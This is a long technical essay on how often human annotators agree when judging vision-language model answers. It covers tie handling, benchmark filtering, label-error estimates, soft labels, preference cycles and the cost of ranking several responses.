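Two of the largest public collections of preferences about images come from websites where people upload a picture, ask a question and vote between the answers of two anonymous models. To check whether these votes can be trusted, both projects compared them with experts' judgements of some of the same conversations. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) used PhD students as experts, and *WILDVISION* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used two experts.

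Other figures come from more specialised tasks. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), experts compared long research reports that AI systems had written from images and web searches. In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), annotators saw an image with two explanations of whether it was a real photograph, and chose the better explanation. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues tested LPOI, their method of training on partly masked images, by asking crowdworkers which of two models had given the more accurate and reliable answer.

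| Study | What annotators compared | Annotators and sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Answers to users' own questions | Three experts with one another, 100 conversations | 77% without ties, 59% with ties |
| Chou and colleagues | The same answers | Users with experts, same 100 conversations | 72% without ties, 56% with ties |
| Lu and colleagues (WildVision) | Answers to users' own questions | Users with two experts, 100 samples | 72.5%, kappa 0.59 |
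| Huang and colleagues | Long research reports | Twelve experts, three per pair, 140 tasks | 69.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Explanations of whether an image is real | Two annotators, 100 pairs | 68.0% on four options, 98.3% where both chose a winner |
| Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | Accuracy of two models' answers | Three crowdworkers per pair, 80 images with questions | Alpha 0.63 to 0.82 |

Measured agreement depends heavily on how ties are treated. Yang and colleagues let annotators choose the first explanation, the second, "Tie" or "Both Bad". The 98.3% agreement covers only the pairs where both annotators named a winner. Since there were 100 pairs in total, it must reflect one disagreement in about 59 pairs. The two annotators disagreed on 32 of the 100 pairs, so in 31 of those disagreements at least one annotator chose "Tie" or "Both Bad". Yang and colleagues suggest that the annotators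 had different thresholds for calling an explanation bad. The paper's abstract gives only the 98.3%, as the human standard against which to compare AI judges.

In VisionArena, agreement between experts fell from 77% to 59% when ties were counted. Having an extra option lowers raw agreement by itself, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. About 29% of WildVision's votes were for a tie or for "both bad". If the VisionArena experts used ties about as often, their 59% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.38, compared with 0.54 when ties are left out. These kappas assume that the percentages are raw rates, which is the most natural reading of Chou and colleagues' term "agreement". If the percentages were already corrected for chance, the kappas would be too low.

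WildVision's 72.5% agreement between users and experts seems to include ties, so the comparable VisionArena figure is probably 56%, not 72%. A kappa of 0.59 at 72.5% agreement implies that chance agreement was about 0.33. WildVision's users voted 2,932 times for the left answer, 2,839 times for the right, 979 times for a tie and 1,326 times for "both bad", which gives a chance agreement of 0.30. With only left and right votes, it would be 0.50. WildVision's experts agreed with its users considerably more often than VisionArena's did, and the reason isn't clear from the published numbers.

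Annotators also tend to agree less when the two answers are close in quality. Yang and colleagues paired models at random, and the models were very unequal. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 94% of its decided comparisons, and four of the other six models won a third or fewer, so many of the pairs must have been easy to judge. Huang and colleagues matched systems of similar quality to avoid trivial comparisons, and their experts agreed less. The LPOI evaluation shows the same tendency within one study. When crowdworkers compared LPOI with ordinary DPO, alpha was 0.74 on images from one benchmark and 0.82 on images from the other. When they compared it with mDPO, a stronger rival, alpha fell to 0.67 and 0.63.

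These samples are small. With 100 independent pairs, an agreement rate of 77% has a margin of error of about eight points, so VisionArena's results do not firmly show that experts agree with one another more than with users. Each LPOI value comes from only 40 images.

Models can be ranked reliably even when agreement on single pairs is low. Chou and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores for each model to 516 expert labels and compared them with the scores from users' votes. The correlation was 0.88 for the scores and 0.87 for the rankings. Individual disagreements largely cancel out in a leaderboard, which averages many votes about each model, but they stay in a training set, which usually contains a single label for each pair of responses.

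### Agreement about whether an answer is correct

People agree much more when they check a fact. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a model write four questions, with answers, about each of 540 images. Two or three annotators saw each image, question and answer, and independently marked the answer correct or incorrect. Across the 2,160 answers, they agreed 98.3% of the time, with an alpha of 0.86.

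The alpha of 0.86 is lower than the 98.3% agreement because the labels are again lopsided. Together, the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 88%, which happens when annotators use one of the two labels about 94% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that reviewers corrected 22% of the answers overall and 42.8% of those to the hardest questions. If annotators had marked 22% of answers incorrect, 98.3% agreement would have given an alpha of about 0.95. The exact alpha is therefore somewhat uncertain, but agreement was high at either value.

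The 0.86 is much higher than the 0.54 for experts who compared answers in VisionArena. But Singla and colleagues had told the model to write questions with one clear, verifiable answer, and annotators who see a proposed answer may be inclined to accept it. VisionArena's users asked whatever they liked, including for jokes and stories. The comparison therefore shows how much agreement a well-chosen factual question can produce, but the same annotators might not agree 98% of the time on whether a typical long answer is correct.

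In *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark for testing reward models and judge models, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) asked experts whether whole responses were correct. In the first version of the task, all three experts gave the same verdict for 61% of responses, so two experts agreed 74% of the time on average. A long response contains many statements, and annotators have to find the errors and decide which are serious enough to count.

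### Getting more agreement from better instructions

Yasunaga and colleagues paid $250 an hour for annotators with expertise in mathematics and in 30 university subjects, and some of these experts still disagreed over details. In one pilot, only some of them flagged a response for its description of a liquid on a garage floor. Those who did objected that the photograph didn't clearly show whether the liquid was water or oil.

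After several pilots, annotators were told to look for major errors and omissions. Major errors were critical misreadings of the image, clear flaws in reasoning, and clear factual mistakes. Ambiguous details, such as the liquid in the mug example, no longer counted. A response like "this is a photo of a person" now failed as a detailed caption because it omitted too much, although nothing in it was false. In the mug example, annotators would probably have disagreed about D ("A kitchen.") under the old instructions, but it fails under the new ones.

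Unanimous agreement on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. For comparisons of two responses, Yasunaga and colleagues report that "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%. The term may mean that no two annotators picked opposite winners, in which case a tie alongside a win would count as agreement, so the figure isn't directly comparable with VisionArena's 77%.

The pilots were not a controlled experiment, and annotators may also have improved with practice. They agree more partly because the label is now less informative, since a response can pass despite several small errors that a user would notice. That is a sensible trade for a benchmark, but it removes the labels needed to train a model to avoid small visual mistakes.

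For general questions, three annotators judged whether the first response was correct, then whether the second was, and then which was better, with ties allowed. Yasunaga and colleagues took the majority verdict on each judgment. They dropped a pair if all three annotators gave different answers to the comparison or if the majority called it a tie. If only one response was correct, the pair went into the benchmark as a test of correctness. If both were correct or both incorrect, it became a test of preference. The annotations therefore record whether the preferred response was correct, which an ordinary pairwise label leaves out.

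For mathematics and specialist knowledge, where the right answer was known, annotators instead checked the reasoning of responses that had reached it. They found flaws in about 40% of these responses, which were left out of the benchmark.

### How filtering raises the published rate

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher agreement, 95.6% excluding ties. Most of this benchmark concerns generated or edited pictures and sequences that mix text with pictures, so the annotators were not comparing written answers about an image. But the paper describes each step of its procedure, which shows how selection affects an agreement rate.

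Three annotators judged each of about 5,900 pairs on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had produced which response. Hu and colleagues kept 3,000 pairs, about half. They applied one filter before the annotators saw anything and three afterwards:

1. Nine judge models compared each pair twice, once in each order. If at least 90% of the verdicts matched, the pair was too easy and they removed it.
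2. They removed pairs whose highest and lowest ratings were more than four points apart, such as a 1 and a 6. These are the pairs on which annotators strongly contradicted one another.
3. They removed pairs with an average rating between 3.0 and 4.0, where the annotators as a group had no clear preference.
4. They removed pairs that the majority of annotators called a tie.

The first filter should lower agreement because it removes easy pairs, on which people tend to agree. The other three raise it because they remove pairs on which annotators disagreed or hesitated. The company that supplied the annotators also had reviewers examine disagreements and correct some of the judgements. The labels are no longer independent after these corrections, which account for part of the agreement between them.

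If annotators agreed on 77% of the 5,900 pairs, as the VisionArena experts did on theirs, all three would agree on about 3,900 of them (65.5%). Filtering could then fill a benchmark of 3,000 pairs entirely with pairs on which all three agreed. The 95.6% is therefore compatible with ordinary disagreement in the full set.

MMRB2's fourth task, reasoning about images, is closer to the usual work of a vision language model, and its selection is stricter still. Annotators judged one response at a time. Hu and colleagues used a response as the winner only if all three annotators found its answer correct and its reasoning free of major errors, so agreement on that judgement is 100% among the winners by construction. They discarded any response whose reasoning the annotators disagreed about.

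A benchmark needs labels that few people would dispute, so none of this is a fault in one. But Hu and colleagues chose the test pairs partly because humans agreed on them, so it is a problem to use the 95.6% to predict how often annotators will agree on a new batch of data, or as the human score that AI judges should match. A buyer of preference data should ask for the agreement rate before filtering and the share of pairs that the filters removed.

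### What disagreement costs

An agreement rate can be turned into an estimate of how often labels are wrong. Assume that one response in each pair really is better, and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.77,$$

which gives $e = 0.13$. About one label in eight is wrong. If the two responses were equally likely to be the better one, the information in a label is one bit minus the uncertainty that the errors leave behind:

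$$1 - H(0.13) = 1 + 0.13\log_2 0.13 + 0.87\log_2 0.87 \approx 0.44 \text{ bits}.$$

Errors at this rate remove more than half of the information in a label. If the annotators who produced LLaVA-RLHF's 10,000 labels agreed 77% of the time, those labels contain at most about 4,400 bits.

Label errors also limit a reward model's test score. Even a model that always picked the better response would match only 87% of single human labels.

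Having more people label the same pair makes the result for that pair more reliable, but it yields less information than having them label different pairs. Under the same assumptions, the majority of three annotators is wrong about 5% of the time. Their three votes together carry 0.78 bits of information, compared with 1.31 bits if each vote were on a different pair. A project still needs some repeated labels to measure disagreement.

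The same model helps to compare people with automatic judges. Huang and colleagues' experts agreed with one another 69.8% of the time, while the benchmark's automatic evaluator matched the majority of three experts 73.5% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority is more reliable than any one of its members. Under the model's assumptions, a fourth expert would match the majority about 76% of the time, slightly more often than the evaluator did.

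The 0.44 bits depends on several assumptions, and real data violates most of them.

If all pairs are equally difficult, 77% agreement implies that 13% of the labels are wrong. If instead 54% of pairs are obvious and annotators guess on the rest, agreement is still 77%, because guessers match half the time, but 23% of the labels are wrong. These are the lowest and highest average error rates that fit the data, as long as errors are independent and annotators do no worse than guessing. In the second case, the average label carries 0.54 bits of information if we know which pairs are obvious, and only 0.22 bits if we don't.

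It is also doubtful that annotators make mistakes independently. In VisionArena, Chou and colleagues added style features to the Bradley-Terry model and found that response length had the most influence on votes. Its coefficient was 0.27 overall, 0.17 for questions about recognising things and people, and 0.46 for captions. Longer captions may be better, but if annotators favour length for its own sake, they will make the same mistakes on the same pairs, and their agreement will overstate their accuracy.

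The last assumption is that one response is better than the other. An annotator who wants a short answer and one who wants a full description can disagree about A and B without either being wrong. How to treat these cases depends on why the annotators disagreed. The calculation also leaves out ties, which account for much of the disagreement in these studies.

### Whether images make people disagree more

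It would be useful to know whether people agree less about answers to images than about answers to text. They might, because annotators can see the same picture differently before they compare any answers, as with the liquid on the garage floor. But a picture also gives them something to check an answer against, unlike a request for advice or a poem, so they might agree more.

None of the studies above measures this effect. Each used images throughout, and comparing their figures with a rate from a text-only project would mix the effect of images with differences in the questions, models, annotators and rules for ties. Comparing text-only and image conversations on VisionArena's website, which handles both through the same interface, wouldn't be enough to isolate the effect either, because people ask different things when they upload a picture.

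A fair test would keep the content fixed and change only how people see it. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, used such a design for a simpler task. Their 115 participants saw two pairs of concepts and chose the pair whose members were closer in meaning. The concepts came from one list of words, each matched to a picture, and could appear as words, pictures or a mixture. For each comparison that several people judged, Li and colleagues calculated the variance $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who chose the second pair. The variance is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when they are evenly split.

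The same design could be used for answers about photographs, though the results wouldn't carry over, because judging the similarity of two concepts is a very different task. One group of annotators would compare responses A and B while looking at the photograph of the mugs, and another would compare them using a careful written description of the photograph. The description would have to mention the colour of every mug and the clock, and a cluttered photograph would be hard to describe without leaving out something the annotators might need.

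## Deciding what a disagreement means and how to use it

Seeing a photograph can make annotators disagree less about some statements and more about others. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people judge each of 225 statements twice, first from a caption and then from the photograph it described. The annotators decided whether the caption or photograph supported the statement, contradicted it or left it open. Disagreement fell for 63 statements and rose for 85, and the average barely changed. The researchers had picked statements that earlier annotators thought the caption left open, so the photographs had a good chance of helping.

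Judging a statement is simpler than comparing two answers, but the result suggests that clear photographs won't eliminate disagreement. How to use a disputed pair depends on why people disagreed, which the labels alone don't record.

### Five disagreements about the mugs

An annotator might prefer B to A because they didn't notice that B calls the red mug green. Asking separately whether each response is correct, as Yasunaga and colleagues did, gives annotators a reason to look for errors before they choose. Showing them the same pair again later also exposes mistakes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a text-only study in which people compared chatbot answers to their own questions. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had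 called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

Having annotators label some items twice also helps distinguish random slips from stable differences in judgment. If random slips caused all disagreement, people would agree with themselves about as often as with one another. So an annotator who agrees with their own earlier labels much more often than with other people's probably has a stable view that the others don't share.

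Some mistakes are visible in a single record, such as when an annotator rates A bad and C good but marks A as the winner. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes removing these contradictions before training but keeping differences of degree, such as when one annotator rates the losing response "normal" and another rates it "bad".

In other cases the image doesn't show which annotator is right. Suppose a response says the mugs are full of coffee, but the camera angle hides their contents. One annotator accepts this as a reasonable guess and another counts it as a hallucination. An option such as "can't tell from the image" would identify these cases. Self-reported confidence is less useful, because annotators on both sides can be sure. Riedler and colleagues' annotators rated their confidence on a six-point scale, and averaged 5.41 for photographs on which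 all five agreed and still 4.76 where they split three to two.

Annotators can also agree on the facts but weigh them differently. Two people may both know that B gets a colour wrong, and one may still prefer it because it mentions the clock and the row. They would answer the correctness questions the same way but differ on the preference question. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which covers images, video and audio, asks annotators to say how one response is better, which would show this difference directly. In text-only data, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people often disagreed over formatting, personal taste and whether the model should have refused to answer.

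Annotators who weigh qualities differently should disagree in a consistent pattern across many pairs. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested for such patterns in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, using text-only data in which four annotators gave each item a label and a written explanation. A classifier identified the annotator 57.3% of the time from one label and explanation, and 96.4% of the time from groups of 50, compared with 25% by chance. Some of this accuracy must come from writing habits, which are weak evidence of preferences. But the annotators also used the labels at different rates, so a collector who records which annotator gave each label can look for consistent differences that no single label would show.

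A milder kind of disagreement arises when annotators differ on how close two responses must be to count as a tie. If the alternative to A is "Three blue mugs and a red one", some people will call a tie and others will slightly prefer A for giving the total. Comparing how often each annotator calls a tie on similar pairs reveals this. It is harder to fix because, as *SoliReward* (2025) points out for generated video, there is no standard threshold for "about equal", and forcing a choice between similar outputs adds noise.

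Finally, some annotators know more about the subject than others. If a response calls the clock a station clock from the 1950s, a clock collector may recognise an error that nobody else would. Having two pools of annotators label the same pairs is a natural way to check for this. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) did this with MultiPref, a text-only dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, but the two pools still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

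These figures don't show that expertise caused the difference. Suppose, leaving ties aside, that any two annotators agree 70% of the time, whichever pool they come from, and make mistakes independently. When two crowdworkers agree on a winner and two experts also agree on one, the two groups would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. The two experts who judged each pair also gave different verdicts on 50.1% of all pairs. A better test is whether an expert agrees with a crowdworker less often than with another expert, and less often than two crowdworkers agree with each other.

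The choice of annotator pool hardly matters for some purposes. Jha ranked the same six models with each pool's labels and got the same order, because most reversals cancelled out. But with ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching pools would change at least one model's rank.

### Noise to remove or variation to keep

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement in language data, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random from systematic variation. A model can learn only the systematic part. Researchers dispute how much of the disagreement in preference data is systematic and whether models should learn it.

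The basic argument for treating disagreement as noise is that some labels are wrong. If a photograph plainly shows a red mug, a vote for "green" is an error, and keeping it weakens the training signal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which covers a text-only reward model, describes a pipeline that corrects or down-weights labels when they conflict with one another and with a trusted reward model. It reports agreement of 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones when people and language models work together, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone. Better labels and the removal of minority views would both raise agreement, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

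Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) take the opposing view in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They use the term human label variation for legitimate differences between annotators, as distinct from mistakes, and argue that developers should preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), even where it doesn't improve accuracy. Their main evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences*, which found disagreement in over 30% of examples in two text-only datasets and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. They recommend recruiting annotators who resemble the intended users and publishing every annotator's labels. They also want to keep ties separate from disagreement, because three annotators who all call a tie agree with one another.

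Their paper reports no new experiments, and they concede that nobody can yet reliably separate error from legitimate variation. Written reasons help but don't solve the problem. The argument also depends on a choice of values, because a developer who wants one model to suit most people can accept that the variation is real and still follow the majority.

There is some multimodal evidence that the choice of scoring method affects which model looks best. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) tested six models on 300 TikTok posts about a German state election. People had answered five questions about each post. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.81 on whether the post was political, 0.48 on whether it was intolerant and 0.38 on whether it encouraged reflection. For the two questions with an alpha above 0.667, Ruiz and colleagues scored models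 against the majority answer. For the other three, they used the squared difference between the share of people who answered yes and the share of the model's five runs that answered yes. If three of five people call a post intolerant and all five runs do too, the score is $(1-0.6)^2$, or 0.16, where lower is better.

People mostly agreed on whether a post concerned the state of Saxony, and on this question the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.84, while the 7-billion one scored only 0.40. The smaller model matched the split in human answers better on the disputed question of intolerance, scoring 0.12 against 0.20, where lower is better. The largest model was slightly better on the other two disputed questions, so smaller models don't always capture disagreement better. The study covers one dataset and classifies posts instead of comparing answers.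 Vague questions may also have caused some of the disagreement that the models were supposed to match.

For answers about images, both positions can apply to the same pair. A collector can settle whether the mug is red by majority vote or by having someone check, and still keep every vote on whether the detail in B makes up for its error. This works only if the annotators answered the two questions separately.

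### What a two-to-one vote means for the scores

Suppose two annotators prefer A to B and one prefers B. Under majority vote, the training record is "A over B", the same as if all three had agreed. Some projects discard the pair because the vote was split. A soft label keeps the proportion. If $q$ is the share of annotators who prefer the first response, and $d$ is its score minus the score of the second, the soft-label version of the Bradley-Terry loss is

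$$L_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(d)-q$, so the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the share of votes, which gives

$$d=\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

For a two-to-one vote, $q$ is 2/3 and the gap is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Majority vote sets $q$ to 1, as a single label does, so the gap has no upper limit.

| Votes for A and B | Majority vote | Discarding split pairs | Soft label |
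|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | Gap grows without limit | Gap grows without limit | Gap grows without limit |
| 2 to 1 | Gap grows without limit | No training record | Gap of 0.69 |

Soft labels don't require special software, because the loss is the average of the ordinary Bradley-Terry losses on the three votes. Entering each vote as a separate record has the same effect. Three votes are too few to justify the unlimited score gap that a unanimous vote would imply, so a common correction adds one imaginary vote to each side. A unanimous vote then implies a gap of $\log 4$, or 1.39, and a two-to-one vote a gap of $\log 1.5$, or 0.41.

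If three annotators label each pair and agree at the VisionArena experts' rate of 77%, discarding the pairs they split on removes about a third of the data. The pairs that remain are mostly easy and uninformative.

But soft labels aren't always the best choice. If the dissenting annotator missed the green mug, majority vote corrects the mistake, while the soft label preserves it. A soft label of one half also can't distinguish annotators who are firmly split from annotators who have no strong preference. One way to address the second problem is to have the reward model predict a spread as well as an average score for each response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops this idea on four text-only datasets with several annotations per pair.

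### Using agreement to measure strength

A soft label treats the share of votes as a probability. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use only its order, on the assumption that pairs with more agreement have larger score gaps. Suppose four annotators all prefer A to D, and three of the four prefer A to B. If $d_1$ is the gap between A and D, and $d_2$ the gap between A and B, the loss is

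$$L=-\log\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}-\log\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}.$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model applied to comparisons instead of responses. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which must come last, so the model also has to get the direction of every preference right. Gaps of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.72, while gaps of 1 and 2 give 1.53. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training would give the same total loss in either case, because A wins both comparisons.

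Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, so the evidence from real annotators covers only text. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. It also matched the final score of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

However, each of those pairs had four annotations, so the method reduced the number of pairs needed but not the number of human judgements. A project that currently buys one label per pair would have to buy many more labels to use it. The comparison also doesn't show whether soft labels made from the same votes would have done as well.

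Other signs of preference strength worked less well. Kaufmann and colleagues ranked each annotator's comparisons by response time because they expected quick decisions to indicate strong preferences, but this didn't help. They suspect that the times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. Asking annotators whether a preference was slight or clear raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance.

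Agreement is also an imperfect measure of how strongly people prefer a response. If response B is identical to A except for one spelling mistake, everyone might prefer A, but only slightly. The method would then learn a large gap from a weak preference.

### When majorities form a cycle

Combining votes can also produce results that no set of scores can fit. Suppose three annotators compare A, B and C:

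- Ana puts accuracy first and thinks a wrong colour is less serious than an invented kettle, so she ranks them A, B, C.
- Ben wants detail, so he ranks them B, C, A.
- Carla didn't notice that the kettle isn't in the photograph. C looks both detailed and correct to her, so she ranks them C, A, B.

Annotators can each be consistent while their majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. For example, Ana and Carla prefer response A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carla prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences only if they contain no such cycle.

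Soft labels don't remove the conflict. Each two-to-one vote implies a gap of 0.69 between two responses' scores, so the three gaps around the circle add up to 2.08. If each response had a single score, the gaps would add up to zero, because the circle ends at the response where it began. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this sum to measure how far pooled preferences are from fitting any single score. The best Bradley-Terry fit here gives all three responses the same score, which is also what it would give if nobody had a preference.

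In this example the cycle comes from a mistake. If someone pointed out the missing kettle, Carla would probably rank A first, and A would then beat both other responses. But an annotator who noticed that it was missing and cared mostly about fluent writing might give the same ranking as Carla without making a mistake.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, had to remove many such cycles when they built MR²Bench-Video, a benchmark for reward models. They collected answers from 19 models to 497 questions about videos, and 1,116 crowdworkers made about 94,000 pairwise judgements, with ties allowed. For each question, they drew a graph with an arrow, or edge, from the preferred answer to the other. The graphs had 57,998 edges in total. A greedy procedure then removed edges until no cycles were left, leaving 45,036 edges. They used a ranking that agreed with all the remaining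 edges as the benchmark's answer.

The procedure deleted 12,962 edges, or 22% of the total, which is about 26 for each question. Each pair of models received about 551 votes across 497 questions, so most edges must represent one person's vote. Nobody could tell from a single deleted vote whether it reflected a missed error, a near tie or a considered preference for a different kind of answer. In the mug example, deleting any one of the three edges removes the cycle, but each deletion leaves a different winner. Choosing the right edge to delete requires knowing about Carla's mistake.

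A graph without cycles can still contain wrong votes, since a mistake that fits with the other votes causes no conflict. As a rough check on how much of the deletion random error explains, suppose all the votes came from one true ranking with 13% mistakes, the rate estimated earlier from 77% agreement. Deleting those mistaken votes would remove every cycle, but the greedy procedure deleted 22% of the votes. The crowdworkers may have made more mistakes than estimated or had different preferences, or the procedure may have deleted more votes than it needed to.

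Yang and colleagues needed one ranking per question, so they had to resolve the cycles. The deleted votes, or at least the share deleted for each question, would also help users of the benchmark. Where that share is high, a reward model that picks a different winner may match a substantial minority of the votes.

### Selecting pairs by a model's uncertainty

Most training pairs have only one label, so there is no human disagreement to measure. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models*, use a model's uncertainty instead. Their reward model writes out its reasoning and then names the better response. They calculate the entropy of the probabilities it gives to possible answers, which is high when the probability is split between the two responses and close to zero when one response gets nearly all of it. In a test on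 80,000 pairs, the model was less accurate where its entropy was higher.

Starting from 17,000 difficult image pairs, they kept the 2,500 with the lowest entropy and trained on them with reinforcement learning.

| Training data | Score on VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.29% |
| All 17,000 pairs | 71.37% |
| 2,500 lowest-entropy pairs | 71.13% |
| The same 2,500, sorted from low to high entropy | 77.15% |
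| 2,500 random pairs | 69.77% |
| 2,500 highest-entropy pairs | 68.97% |

Selection alone therefore matched the full set with 15% of the data, and improved on it only when the pairs were also sorted. Without sorting, the selected pairs raised the score on reasoning questions from 68.77% to 84.54% but lowered the score on hallucination from 76.50% to 68.49%. The published comparisons don't include the full set in sorted order, so the effect of sorting without selection isn't clear.

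A model's uncertainty is also a poor guide to how uncertain people are. Riedler and colleagues compared the entropy of 13 vision language models with two signs of human uncertainty, disagreement and low confidence. On photographs, the median correlation was only 0.147. A pair may have high entropy because it depends on a detail that is obvious to people but that the model fails to detect, such as a small mug in the background. Discarding that pair as noise would remove a useful training example.

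*Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026) takes the opposite approach and looks for difficult cases. Three models classify each generated image for safety, and the method keeps images on which they split or on which all three contradict the model under test. After a split, the method gives each model the others' reasons and has it classify the image again. If they still disagree, three stronger models vote. A majority of models can still be wrong about what an image shows.

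## Collecting rankings of several responses

Having several people label the same pair shows where they disagree, but each extra label costs about as much as the first. A group ranking instead gets several comparisons from one annotator, who reads three or more responses to the same image and prompt and puts them in order, with ties allowed. The annotator studies the image once, and the order implies a result for every pair. Whether this is cheaper than collecting separate pairwise labels depends on how long a ranking takes and how much of it is reliable.

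### How many responses

A label with $k$ possible answers carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information. There are $n!$ ways to order $n$ responses without ties, so a full ranking carries at most $\log_2(n!)$ bits.

| What the annotator gives | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two | 2 | 1 bit |
| The best of four | 4 | 2 bits |
| The best and the worst of four | 12 | 3.6 bits |
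| A full order of four | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| A full order of eight | 40,320 | 15.3 bits |

A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise labels, which a training set may list as separate records. These labels are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the record "A over C" adds no information. Six independent choices between two responses have $2^6 = 64$ possible outcomes, but only 24 of these are consistent with a ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle.

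One mistake by an annotator can also affect several of the six records. In the mug example, an annotator who puts honesty first might rank the responses A, D, B, C, while another with the same priorities who doesn't notice that the photograph has no kettle might rank them C, A, D, B. That oversight reverses three of the six pairs. If six people had judged one pair each, one person's oversight could have made only one label wrong. A dataset's description should therefore give the number of groups as well as the number of pairs, and pairs from one group should never appear in both the training and the test data.

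### The break-even time

Let $t_2$ be the time it takes to judge one pair and $t_4$ the time it takes to rank four responses. Before allowing for mistakes, pairs yield at most $1/t_2$ bits per second and rankings $4.6/t_4$. Ranking four pays if

$$t_4 < 4.6\,t_2.$$

By the same reasoning, picking the best of four pays if it takes less than twice as long as judging a pair.

The time an annotator spends can be split into studying the image and prompt ($f$), reading one response ($r$) and making one comparison ($c$). The most efficient way to sort four items needs 4.67 comparisons on average, so

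$$\frac{t_4}{t_2} = \frac{f+4r+4.67c}{f+2r+c}.$$

If annotators spent all their time comparing responses, ranking four would take 4.67 times as long as labelling one pair, and ranking would gain nothing. If they spent it all reading responses, ranking four would take only twice as long. A ranking's advantage therefore comes entirely from not having to read the same material again. Suppose an annotator takes 20 seconds to study the photograph, 15 to read each response and 5 to compare two. A pair then takes 55 seconds and a ranking of four takes 103, so the ranking yields about 2.4 times as much information per minute.

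Annotator mistakes reduce the number of pairwise labels that one ranking is worth. Suppose four responses have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the annotator's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. The annotator then puts the best response first 64% of the time but gets the whole order right only 31% of the time. If all 24 orders are equally likely to be the true one, a ranking carries 1.40 bits of information about the true order, while a judgement on one random pair of these responses carries 0.36 bits. One ranking is therefore worth about 3.9 pairwise labels. Four pairwise labels could also come from four different photographs, which would give the model more variety to learn from.

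### Measured times

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people judging whether words were positive or negative. Labelling one word took 4.4 seconds. Picking the most positive or most negative of four words and labelling it took 6.5 seconds. Ranking four words from most to least positive and marking where the positive ones ended took 17.3 seconds. Their fitted formula gives an estimate of 8.5 seconds for ranking two words, so ranking four took about twice as long, well below the break-even point.

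Picking collected even more information per second than ranking. A pick from four words, with its label, carries up to 3 bits, or 0.46 bits per second. A ranking with its boundary has 120 possible answers, which is 6.9 bits, or 0.40 bits per second. The paper lists about 4.3 bits for this format, which doesn't match its own formula. A plain label carries 0.23 bits per second.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues then simulated annotators from existing human data and counted how many answers a classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. It needed 1,310 labels, 468 picks or 191 rankings. At the measured time per answer, that is about 95 minutes of labelling, 51 of picking or 55 of ranking. Ranking took one-seventh as many answers as labelling but more than half as much time, and it was no faster than picking.

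Even if rankings yield more per labelled example, they therefore may not yield more for the same time or money. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), which simulates ways to order texts by bias, counts a ranking of a small group as one call, the same as a judgement on one pair. That may suit a project that uses a language model billed per request, but it leaves out the reading time that a human annotator would need.

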